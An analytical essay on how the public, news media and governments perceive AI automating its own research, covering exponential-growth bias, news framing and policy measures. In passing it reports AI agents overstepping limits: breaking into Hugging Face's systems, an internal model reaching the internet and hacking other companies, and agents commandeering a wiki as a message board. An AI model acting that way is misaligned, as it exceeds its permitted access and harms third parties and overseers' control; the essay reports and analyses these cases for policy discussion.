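The coronavirus let psychologists study how people judge real exponential growth. In late March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans online to estimate the number of cases on each of the past five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The average estimates formed almost a straight line. Participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth over the whole period by 45.7 percent. They made these errors even though the numbers had already been in the news.

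In a second study, Lammers and colleagues reminded half of the participants that cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget this. In a third, they told everyone the doubling time but asked half to work towards a 15-day forecast in three-day steps. That half's final estimates were 173 percent higher than the others'. In both studies, participants who got help also supported social distancing more, although the statistical evidence for this was much weaker than for the bias itself.

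Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested different wordings of the same problem on 459 Swiss university students outside science and technology. Told that a country has 974 cases and that they grow by 26 percent a day, students gave a median guess of 15,000 cases after 30 days. The correct answer is about a million. Students who read instead that cases double every three days, which is the same growth rate, gave a median guess of 256,000. When students were asked how long it would take to reach a million cases, the median answer was correct. Students who knew that other people underestimate such growth still underestimated it themselves.

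The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Suppose that an AI system can do tasks that take a skilled person 1 hour, and that this task length doubles every 4 months. After a year it has doubled three times, to 8 hours. Someone who sees that it grew by 7 hours in the first year might add another 7 for the second:

| Months | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours, doubling every 4 months | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
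| Hours, on a straight line | 1 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 8 | 10.3 | 12.7 | 15 |

After two years, the person expects 15 hours, which is less than two working days, but doubling gives 64 hours, which is more than a working week. The straight-line estimate is also too high in the first year, much as Lammers's participants guessed too high for the early days. This example illustrates the bias and is not a forecast, since the doubling may not continue.

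It also doesn't show an intelligence explosion, in which the time between doublings would shrink. People who misjudge steady doubling would presumably misjudge this accelerating growth even more, but none of these experiments tested that.

The wording that helped the Swiss students might help here. "Doubles every four months" should be easier to follow than "grows by 19 percent a month", though both describe the same growth. Logarithmic charts, where equal distances mean equal multiplications, can also help. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) found that people predicted the growth of an epidemic much more accurately from a logarithmic chart than from an ordinary one.

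### Does this bias explain the difference?

The experiments are about number series and epidemics, not AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) applies the idea to AI by analogy without testing it, and leaves open whether the exponential trend extends to real-world tasks.

In Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026), 51 percent of Americans said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, which is consistent with the bias. But people who had never thought much about AI might say the same. The bias also doesn't stop the public from noticing speed, since a majority calls AI development "too fast".

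The bias also doesn't easily explain why specialists see things differently. Researchers have found it among people with advanced training in mathematics, and specialists can still be surprised, as METR's team was by how much Anthropic sped up. Specialists may do better than the public because they look at charts of doubling times at work, rather than because they have better intuitions.

Expecting endless doubling could also be a mistake. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve, in which growth speeds up and then slows down, to METR's data on task length. They found that the turning point had already passed. If so, a person who expected a straight line might be closer to the truth than one who expected endless doubling. METR's later finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is hard to reconcile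 with a slowdown, although it concerns one company and a different measure. Ge and colleagues say they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

### Robots, jargon and missing victims

Science fiction could make the risk harder to recognise. A film villain usually has a goal and a body, or at least a voice. Automated AI research looks like software editing other software, and it could go wrong without any person or machine intending it. A person who expects killer robots may look at a chatbot and dismiss the risk as fiction.

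The idea that science fiction films hinder public understanding of this risk has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked US adults what type of AI first came to mind, and 8 percent named robots or something from science fiction, compared with 29 percent who named chatbots. A first association doesn't show what someone believes, though, and some people do mention *The Terminator* when they describe their fear of losing control. The film may even make the danger easier for them to imagine. The poll asked about AI in general, so it doesn't show whether films help or hinder understanding of automated research.

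Perhaps more importantly, fewer than half a percent of the respondents named AI agents. People who think of AI as a tool that answers questions have to change that view before the idea of AI doing AI research makes much sense to them.

The vocabulary doesn't help the public grasp the risk. "Recursive" is a programmers' word, "self-improvement" suggests a program tinkering with its own code, and "explosion" suggests something sudden and loud. "AI R&D automation" is more accurate but sounds bureaucratic. Field's survey found many AI researchers unfamiliar with the terms of AI safety, so the public probably knows them even less well. But the survey didn't test whether plainer words would improve understanding of the risk, and an unfamiliar term may not be an obstacle once someone explains it.

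The risk also has no visible victim, which plausibly makes it harder to grasp, though this hasn't been established. If Anthropic's research goes twice as fast, nobody falls ill that day. The harm that specialists fear lies in the future and depends on several further steps, each of them disputed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Axios reports that the incident rattled Washington. But the break-in didn't show people AI speeding up the development of its successors.

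### Concerns closer to home

Losing jobs to AI is easier to worry about than AI automating its own research, because most adults have had a job. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 71 percent of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30 percent of employed Americans feared that AI could make their job obsolete.

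For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 US adults open questions between 23 March and 3 April 2026 and recorded their spoken answers. When one question quoted an AI executive's warning that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, people talked about their own work, their households and whether they could stay financially secure.

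They reacted even more strongly to a question about Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok had produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, many without their consent, and more than 23,000 of children. The most common reaction was outrage and disgust, and many people blamed Musk personally. Although 13 percent hadn't heard about the incident, it was easy to understand who had suffered and who might be responsible.

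Data centres are tangible because people can live next to them. Axios wrote in September 2026 that the backlash against AI had until then focused largely on lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. Data centres may also run the experiments that lead to the next model, but people can't tell from their power bills what the computers are working on.

The polls show that these concerns are widespread, but not whether they distract people from the risk of automated AI research. A parent who gets angry about Grok may stop reading about AI, or may start paying attention to what else AI companies are doing. None of these pollsters followed the same people over time to find out which happens.

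Making the risk more concrete wouldn't necessarily make people more afraid of it. When Slingshot Strategies asked about AI in war, mentioning mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, most respondents were opposed. When it described how the US military had used AI to identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, a plurality expressed support. The two questions differed in more than specificity, so the comparison is rough. But a concrete account of automated research, such as an agent fixing bugs in training code overnight, could also strike people as useful and fairly harmless.

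## How do the news media present it?

People who have never watched a coding agent work depend mostly on the news to learn that AI helps build AI, but nobody seems to have counted how often news stories mention it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that large-scale research on public discussion of AI is still scarce, and existing studies look at broader subjects, such as existential risk. Most of their data predates the summer of 2026, when recursive self-improvement (RSI) became a big story.

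### How much coverage is about long-term risk?

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the widest count of news coverage, drawing on 42,853 English-language articles about AI published by outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify the 16,312 articles that reported harm from AI and sort the harms by type. About half of these articles covered harms to society, such as job losses and election disinformation, and a third covered legal problems, such as discrimination and invasions of privacy. Only 7.2 percent, or under 3 percent of all the articles collected, covered existential risks, which included human extinction and losing control of AI.

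These figures are rough. When the researchers checked GPT-4o's sorting against their own, it scored 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They also couldn't download most of the articles they found, often because of paywalls, so the sample probably includes too few articles from newspapers that charge readers. A story about AI speeding up AI research would count as existential only if it mentioned something like extinction or loss of control.

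The same three researchers got a much higher number in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which used different categories. Of the US articles that reported harms, 20 percent covered "AI system safety, failures and limitations". But that category includes both chatbot errors and threats to human survival. Left-leaning outlets tended to write about problems with chatbots, such as how easily people can get round their safeguards, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about AI that might annihilate humanity.

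North American news is more negative about AI than news elsewhere, but it is also more negative about other things. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to identify the moral of 8,924 AI articles published between January 2022 and September 2024. The articles came from 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The North American articles were 15 percentage points more likely to have a moral about caution, and about 33 percent of them were negative in tone, compared with 13 to 15 percent elsewhere. But among North American articles that weren't mainly about AI, 41 percent were negative, so journalists there were less negative about AI than about their other subjects.

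After Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the difference in caution shrank to 5 points. This adjustment may be too large, since articles that warn of harm nearly always sound negative. Still, if a reader in Toronto sees one alarming AI story after another, that is partly because North American newspapers use a negative tone in general.

Alarming coverage can also leave out how AI could speed up its own development. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers, all of which commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Nuclear weapons don't help anyone design better ones, so readers can learn from that comparison how severe the harm could be, but not why AI might become that dangerous quickly.

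### Who gets quoted?

Companies shaped AI news long before it covered RSI. In a 2018 project, researchers in Oxford reviewed eight months of AI coverage in six British outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about new industry announcements, initiatives and products, including running shoes and sex robots, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. The institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that a third of the sources came from industry and only about 17 percent were academics.

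*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found an even stronger tilt in The New York Times. In Barakat's sample of AI articles from January to March 2024, 67 percent of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. Reporters usually called these people "experts", but one article called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". The word "chatbot" appeared 180 times, while terms for the technology behind chatbots appeared fewer than 20 times. The imbalance is large, although Barakat doesn't give the number of articles and works for a firm that is critical of the industry's power.

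News coverage has usually been more positive when it quotes companies. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three leading US dailies, found that the tone was generally cautious but more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. The pattern may be reversed for RSI, because many of the people warning about it work at the companies. A reporter who interviewed only insiders in September 2026 might well have written a more frightening article than one who interviewed only professors. Whether an article based only on insiders was positive or frightening, its readers would have had no independent source to tell them whether the companies' numbers meant much.

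Few readers had heard much from Anthropic, which later published most of those numbers. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, by the media-measurement firm Carma, examined 12,000 articles from 2025. OpenAI got 22 percent of the coverage of AI companies, and Anthropic got 4 percent. OpenAI's Sam Altman got 33 percent of the coverage of AI leaders, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei got 4 percent.

### Six reports from the autumn of 2026

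The six articles below can show which frames exist, but not how common they are. A frame is the angle from which a report presents a subject, including the problem, cause and remedy it selects. The first article is an Associated Press (AP) explainer that ran in Fortune as *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). The second is the column in which Axios described an "AI twilight zone" between underwhelmed users and frightened insiders. The others are an interview in the Harvard Gazette, *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026); a science news story in Live Science, *Could AI ever build itself?*; an explainer in the Indian newspaper Financial Express; and a report in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("Artificial Intelligence").

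| Report | What prompted it | Main sources | Explains the loop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune | Anthropic's figure for how much research Claude leads, and calls for a slowdown | Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, John Thickstun of Cornell, company announcements | Yes, with rival definitions |
| Axios | A researcher's resignation from Anthropic | Company insiders, members of Congress | No |
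| Harvard Gazette | A month of warnings from AI companies | Jonathan Zittrain, professor of law and computer science | Yes |
| Live Science | A preprint from China | The preprint | Yes |
| Financial Express | Anthropic's filings for its share sale | Anthropic | Yes, but overstates how far it has got |
| Ta Nea | Anthropic's decision to wait two weeks before using a new model to build successors | Reuters, Trishan Panch of Harvard's school of public health | Yes |

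The Greek explanation, from Panch, may be the clearest. It contrasts the popular image of a malicious program that rebuilds its own mind overnight with the everyday research tasks that engineers have in mind. In the Harvard Gazette, Zittrain compares recursion to tracing your ancestors by asking who your parents are, then who their parents are, and so on. He adds that someone has to decide what counts as a "better" AI, a complication that most short explanations omit. If people let each new model refine that definition, the models a few generations later could be very different from what anyone intended.

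Readers learn little about the research from the pictures. Fortune used a photograph of Amodei at Davos, Live Science used a stock image, and Axios made its own illustration with stock pictures. These choices are understandable, because an agent changing a training script looks like text on a screen. But a portrait of a chief executive suggests that the story is about him.

### What the frames leave out

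The Axios column is the most alarming of the six and the only one that never mentions AI building AI. It reports that an Anthropic researcher quit over the danger, that a senior colleague who stayed estimated the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade at above 10 percent, and that senators from both parties were worried. It doesn't explain how AI could go from useful chatbots to killing humanity, so readers can do little but decide whether to trust the insiders.

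The Harvard Gazette also opens with loss of control, imagining humans as a "removable obstacle". A reader who stopped after the introduction would miss Zittrain's calmer answers. He stresses how hard it is to start such a loop, and says that anyone with a firm timetable strikes him as "deluded or selling something".

Reports about loss of control often describe AI agents as "going rogue". Moody (2026) objects in Techdirt that this treats software like a person and suits clickbait headlines. In one of his examples, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. He writes that OpenAI seems to have known about it for months without disclosing it. Calling the agents "rogue" draws attention to them and away from the company's silence.

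Some critics worry that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. A study by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that it doesn't, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025).

News outlets can frame the same article differently through their headlines. Fortune emphasized danger by running the AP's text under Aguirre's remark that full autonomy is "the worst idea in the history of humanity". The Indian business newspaper Mint presented the subject as a technical milestone, running the same text as *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* and adding that leading labs say this is near. Fortune's headline also called Aguirre a physics professor but left out that he runs the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. The article mentions both jobs.

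Writers who present RSI as a race usually assume that someone can win it. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026), a TIME article from August, describes Anthropic and OpenAI racing to automate research. In Axios, Senator Chris Murphy accused companies of being in a "blind race to build a death machine first". The race frame explains well why no company wants to slow down alone. It fits less well if returns to research diminish, because the leader may then gain no lasting advantage, or if winning would harm the winner as much as everyone else, as in Conitzer's game.

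Technical explainers can make the subject sound less alarming. Live Science introduced RSI as a possible way to control the soaring cost of developing models. The preprint it covered ranks systems from Level 1, where people still direct most of the development, to Level 5. The scale helps readers see that RSI happens by degrees, but it can also make full automation look like the natural next step. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, from June, explained both the fear and the obstacles. It noted that AI may soon do all of a programmer's coding, but that it could be longer before AI can negotiate for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised.

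### Does AI-written code mean that AI builds itself?

The clearest errors came in coverage that framed developments as milestones. Financial Express reported that AI writes over 80 percent of Anthropic's code, treated this as an early stage of recursive self-improvement (RSI), and stated that RSI was "already entering practical application". That is defensible under a loose definition, but the article defined RSI as AI designing the next generation "without requiring significant human intervention", which the share of code written by AI can't establish. Anthropic itself wrote of full RSI, "We are not there yet", and said it isn't inevitable.

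Financial Express also explained the loop by saying that if an AI becomes 10 percent smarter, it theoretically becomes 10 percent faster at making itself smarter. This explanation leaves out the main technical dispute, which is how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

A third claim in the article, that the companies' own safety policies require pauses and outside audits at certain RSI thresholds, could falsely reassure readers. These policies are voluntary, and Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

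Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, from June, handled the same figures better. It stated plainly that no AI can build its successor without significant human involvement, and reported Anthropic's warning that more code doesn't mean better code. It also said that the feedback loop was "already running at Anthropic". That is true of weak recursion, but a reader who doesn't know the distinction might think the article contradicts itself.

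The AP's reporters avoided the problem by giving both definitions and by noting that Claude still works under supervision. Thickstun told them that a kind of RSI has been going on for years. Aguirre answered that Anthropic's charts show research getting "closer and closer to fully autonomous". The charts show Claude leading more tasks, but Anthropic's definition of leading includes a person who corrects and approves the work, so even 100 percent on that measure wouldn't show full autonomy.

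### Hype before a share sale?

In June, when Anthropic called for the option to slow AI development, the Hindustan Times article granted that readers might be cynical, because any market leader would like its competitors to stop trying to catch up. *RSI Is the New AGI*, published by the online education company DeepLearning.AI the same month, collected similar suspicions. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick saw "some marketing" in Anthropic's account, but also "a lot of very sincere beliefs". The analyst Michael Spencer pointed out that investors had just put huge sums into start-ups working on self-improvement.

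Salvaggio made the most developed version of this criticism in Tech Policy Press on 17 November 2026, two days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. The article's photograph showed Anthropic's logo in front of a stock market chart. He pointed to the company's financial interest and its reliance on easily checked tasks, and raised the more basic question of what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is.

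The agents in a research swarm are copies with the same training, so Salvaggio expects them to converge on the same ideas. He compares them to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound is only noise. To keep improving, the system needs a source of variety and a signal for which changes are improvements. An automatic test can provide that signal when the task is to write code, but he doubts that anything equally good exists for the other parts of the system.

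The comparison works only if the loop receives no new information from outside. Agents at an AI company run experiments, and a failed training run gives them information that none of the copies had. But an experiment can answer only a question that somebody thought to ask, so his doubt about choosing good questions still applies. That doubt is a much better argument against strong recursion than against weak recursion, where people can supply the variety.

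Salvaggio expected defenders to dismiss the failed research experiment he cites on the grounds that it tested existing models, which nobody claims can already improve themselves. This is a fair reply to one experiment, but people who rely on it should say what result from a future model would change their minds. Otherwise, no experiment could count against their view.

Others defend the motives of the people giving the warnings. Axios reported that Amodei and others had told it similar things for years before the share sale. It also reported that the labs were in "full panic" because the public dislikes AI, and feared that both parties would rush to slow or stop it. Frightening people would probably make that problem worse. The labs may also be describing progress in unreleased models. Their motives could still be mixed, since someone can sincerely fear a technology and also profit when investors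 believe it is powerful.

Another defence is the forecasters' record. Zittrain noted that some of the most aggressive predictions about AI from 10 or 15 years ago have come true. Dean Ball thinks the debate about RSI has become "dramatically oversimplified", but he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that people who fear it have been right about a great deal so far and that nobody should dismiss them out of hand. Correctly predicting how capable AI would become is some evidence of good judgement, but it isn't evidence about whether people will lose control of AI.

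People in the industry also disagreed. According to Hyperdimensional, David Holtz at OpenAI and Seb Krier at Google DeepMind, both writing in a personal capacity, responded sceptically to METR's study of Anthropic. Sceptics complained about the redactions, or argued that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR had already rejected faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Holtz and Krier work for Anthropic's competitors, so they too could be suspected of a commercial motive.

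### Why newsrooms might cover it this way

Reporters depend on AI companies because most of what anyone knows about automated AI research comes from them. Anthropic, or someone leaving it, prompted four of the six reports in the table. This may partly reflect how this small set of articles was gathered, but it fits the older British finding that company announcements drive AI news. A company can therefore influence when the subject is in the news. If Anthropic stopped publishing its figures, many of the stories would not appear, even though the work would continue.

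Reporters who want interviews or early access to a model also have a reason to stay on good terms with the company that makes it. That could soften coverage, but the studies of sourcing cover only whom reporters quoted, so they can't show what reporters held back.

A shortage of specialist reporters is another plausible cause. It takes some knowledge to see that a share of merged code is not the same as a share of research, and a general reporter with an hour to write has little time to acquire it. Nobody seems to have published a count of journalists who can make such distinctions. Through news agencies, a few writers can reach the readers of many outlets. The AP's explainer ran in both Fortune and Mint, and Ta Nea took much of its report from Reuters. Careful agency reporting benefits all of those readers, but a mistake would spread just as widely.

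Some of the money for journalism comes from people with a stake in AI or strong views about it. In 2023 OpenAI agreed to pay the Associated Press to use part of its archive. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for reporters to work in newsrooms, has received grants from funders worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Such funding can pay for expertise that a newspaper couldn't otherwise afford, and accepting it doesn't mean that the funder influenced a story. But the funding could affect which subjects get a full-time reporter. Researchers could check for effects on coverage by comparing grant-funded reporters' articles with those of other reporters at the same outlets.

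## How do governments and policy bodies present it?

Few official documents name automated AI research as a risk, explain what it is, and require someone to act on it. Most deal with dangers that a particular model might pose, such as hacking or help with biological weapons, and pay little attention to how the company built the model.

### Rules that start at release

Many safety rules take effect when a company puts a product on the market. Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, uses it to help design a successor, and releases it in September. A rule that requires a safety report at release has no effect until September, after the model has done eight months of research. The rule would not apply at all if the company never released the model.

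California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier AI companies to publish a framework for managing risks, and the framework must cover models that a company uses only internally, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress. But neither law requires companies to disclose anything specific to automated research, so a company could comply without revealing how much of its research AI does or how fast that share is growing.

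The two laws also don't cover some incidents involving internal models. Fist and colleagues write that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had gained access to the open internet and hacked other companies' systems. SB 53 does protect whistleblowers, which could help a researcher who reasonably believes that automated research at her company has created a catastrophic danger.

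Toner and colleagues warn that the EU AI Act may not cover models used internally outside the EU, which could exclude most internal use at American companies. They also conclude that the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, like SB 53, does little to reveal how far companies have automated their research.

One article of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people who oversee them can understand what the systems can and can't do. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify well how much understanding is enough. The requirement also concerns supervisors, who could oversee a system competently without knowing how other AI systems helped to build it.

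Some members of the US Congress have proposed rules that come closer to the specialists' concern. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would require companies to regularly send the Department of Commerce a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and say whether internal use played a part.

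Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act from June 2026, passes all three parts of the test. As Fist and colleagues quote it, a company would have to report an internal model that has shown it can "materially accelerate or automate the research, development, evaluation, engineering, or improvement" of advanced AI systems. The bill also mentions the danger that this could "significantly compress timelines" for more capable systems, so its drafters evidently knew the argument.

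However, the duty applies only if the model has shown this ability "when unprompted". Agents at AI companies mostly do research because somebody asked them to. A company could argue that an agent that ran a thousand experiments on an engineer's instructions doesn't count, however much it sped up the work. The drafters may have meant something broader, but read literally, the duty applies only to a model that starts improving AI on its own initiative.

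In January 2024 the US government used the Defense Production Act, which gives it powers over private industry for national defence, to gather this kind of information privately from AI developers. That September it proposed a rule to make the reporting continuous, but never finalised it.

One of the plainest official warnings so far appeared in an S-1, a filing that describes a company's business and risks to potential investors and that few other people read. Anthropic wrote in its S-1, which it amended before its share sale, that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as quoted by Hyperdimensional.

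### Voluntary promises and joint declarations

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board of directors.

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reports that companies will monitor their models "during training and deployment around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and make sure the models don't hack into systems. None of the accord's four commitments mentions automated research.

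The words "training and deployment" could cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, if the company counts this as deployment. But AI could double the speed of a company's research without hacking anything or designing a weapon, and controls on those dangers would not detect the speedup. The accord's phrase "areas like" allows a company to add automated research to its list but doesn't require it.

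According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord is not a law and does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* takes a more favourable view. The institute, a libertarian think tank, likes the accord's flexibility and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break their public promises. That would give the accord some force, but not on automated research, because the accord contains no promises about it. Cato also complains that the accord doesn't say when the government may intervene, which would matter a great deal if research suddenly accelerated.

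A week earlier, 22 political leaders had signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched as the UN General Assembly met. The leaders wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", and repeated warnings from scientists and executives that its development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. They didn't name automated research as a possible cause.

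The leaders called for "mandatory pre-deployment testing", which has the same weakness as other release-based rules if deployment means public release. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". Those thresholds could include one for automating AI research, but Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the call is not binding and doesn't set any thresholds. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that the call doesn't explicitly ask for a slowdown either.

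Campaigners at the Future of Life Institute wanted something more specific. Their policy director, Mark Brakel, responded with a statement, calling in its title for pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) immediately.

In November, Canada, France and four other countries joined ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, in the Paris call for AI safety and security. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), on the Canadian prime minister's website, begins with the shared goal of AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". The companies committed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. BetaKit adds that it isn't clear how anyone will enforce these commitments,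 and that Google and Meta hadn't signed.

The US and Chinese governments signed neither declaration, but they have talked to each other. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that on 20 September their economic officials discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI. After Trump met Xi Jinping later that week, Axios reported that the two countries had agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence". A channel for incidents could help one government warn the other about an AI agent that has escaped human control. It is less suited to a gradual loss of human understanding inside a company, which may never produce an incident to report.

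Chinese and Western scientists had already agreed on a much more specific rule at a 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing: AI systems must not copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". The group, which included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, put this rule first on its list of red lines, under the heading "Autonomous Replication or Improvement".

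The word "assistance" makes the IDAIS-Beijing rule stricter than it first appears. A person can approve a new model with one click, but assistance requires people to take part in the work. The rule would forbid strong recursion even if a manager signed off on it, but would still allow weak recursion. It also applies whether or not a company releases anything. Bodkin and colleagues argue that meaningful compliance requires people to understand what they approve. However, the rule comes from a statement by scientists, and no company or government has to follow it.

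| Document | Status | What it requires on automated AI research | Covers models used only internally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | State laws | No specific disclosure | Yes, through published frameworks |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Federal bill | A report if a model shows "unprompted" that it can accelerate or automate it | Yes |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Nothing specific | Depends on what counts as deployment |
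| Leaders' call of September 2026 | Not binding | Nothing specific | Depends on what counts as deployment |
| IDAIS-Beijing statement | Scientists' statement | Human approval and assistance | Yes |

### Two reports for policymakers

Some policy researchers have tried to explain the subject to governments directly. *When AI Builds AI*, Toner and colleagues' report on the Georgetown workshop, calls automated AI research "a potential source of major strategic surprise". This national security language suits readers who plan for unlikely events. Officials can accept that the government should have a plan for an intelligence explosion without believing that one is coming.

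The workshop's participants disagreed too much about the likely pace of automation to settle on strong recommendations, so Toner and colleagues set out options instead. The participants were most interested in transparency. Companies could give sensitive details to the government and publish a more general account, alongside the indicators the report proposes.

Compulsory disclosure could backfire, however. Some participants with government experience said companies were willing to share information informally. A legal requirement might give company lawyers more say over what officials hear. It could also lock in measures that soon become outdated. The participants were divided over how much disclosure should be voluntary.

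Toner and colleagues also consider how automated research would affect other policies. Computing power would become more valuable, because a company with more chips could run more automated researchers. The US and its allies could then use controls on chips to slow their competitors. Policies could fail if they assume that freely downloadable models are never far behind the best ones, because companies might improve their internal models too fast for anyone else to keep up. The report also raises the possibility of using intelligence services to find out how far foreign companies have got.

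The Institute for Progress published its report in August 2026, after more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fist and colleagues examined three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow it down is a good response.

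They found some support for the first claim. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers in a similar amount of time. METR's simple forecasting model suggests that AI will do over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. Fist and colleagues also write that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. That figure is cautious, because the METR page they cite gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024.

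The evidence that automation was already accelerating AI progress was weaker in August. Anthropic's benchmarking suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend, but Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent acceleration. Three months later, METR's study of Anthropic estimated that progress there had roughly doubled. An update of the report would have to take that study into account.

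Fist and colleagues judge the second claim plausible but hard to measure. They worry that AI could give attackers new abilities before defenders can respond. Software companies can use a new model to find and patch weaknesses before its public release, but nobody can protect people against a new virus so quickly. They also fear loss of control and concentrated power. As an example of concentrated power, they cite the Dutch East India Company, which killed, enslaved or expelled most of the population of the Banda Islands to get a monopoly on nutmeg. The example shows what a company with too much power can do, but it provides little evidence about how likely an AI company is to get such power.

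On the third claim, they concluded that "pacing" is too vague to judge and proposed giving it an if-then form. The government would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips to other work, such as safety research or useful applications of existing models. AI could still improve much faster than it does today, but the aim would be to avoid, for example, a daily jump in hacking ability as large as Claude Mythos's.

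Few of the report's 23 recommendations would limit research now. Fist and colleagues chose measures that would be useful even if the risk proved small. Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year, and the centre could place staff inside AI companies. Government and industry would develop ways to check what an AI data centre is doing, so that countries could verify each other's compliance with an agreement. The US would also use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid improvements in AI.

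Their advice on disclosure is surprisingly mild. They say information about automated research is of "extraordinary public interest", yet recommend that companies publish it voluntarily, and would legally require only information about managing the risks. Companies seem unlikely to volunteer much more, given how much Anthropic redacted from METR's study.

The report's recommendations to prepare to slow down and to extend America's lead are also in tension. In a shorter version for the blog Noahpinion, Fist and Khan argue that a lead would give the US more time to manage the risks. A reader asked in the comments how this fits with a plan to move effort away from ever more capable models. A country that is far ahead has time to pause, but it may have to automate its research faster to stay ahead.

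### China, jobs, products and control

Trump mostly presents AI as a contest with China. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said when he signed the accord, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. He added that there would probably be no second place. In this framing, AI that speeds up AI research is an advantage to gain before China does. The framing has no obvious place for the danger that everyone loses control of the resulting AI, in which case both countries would lose.

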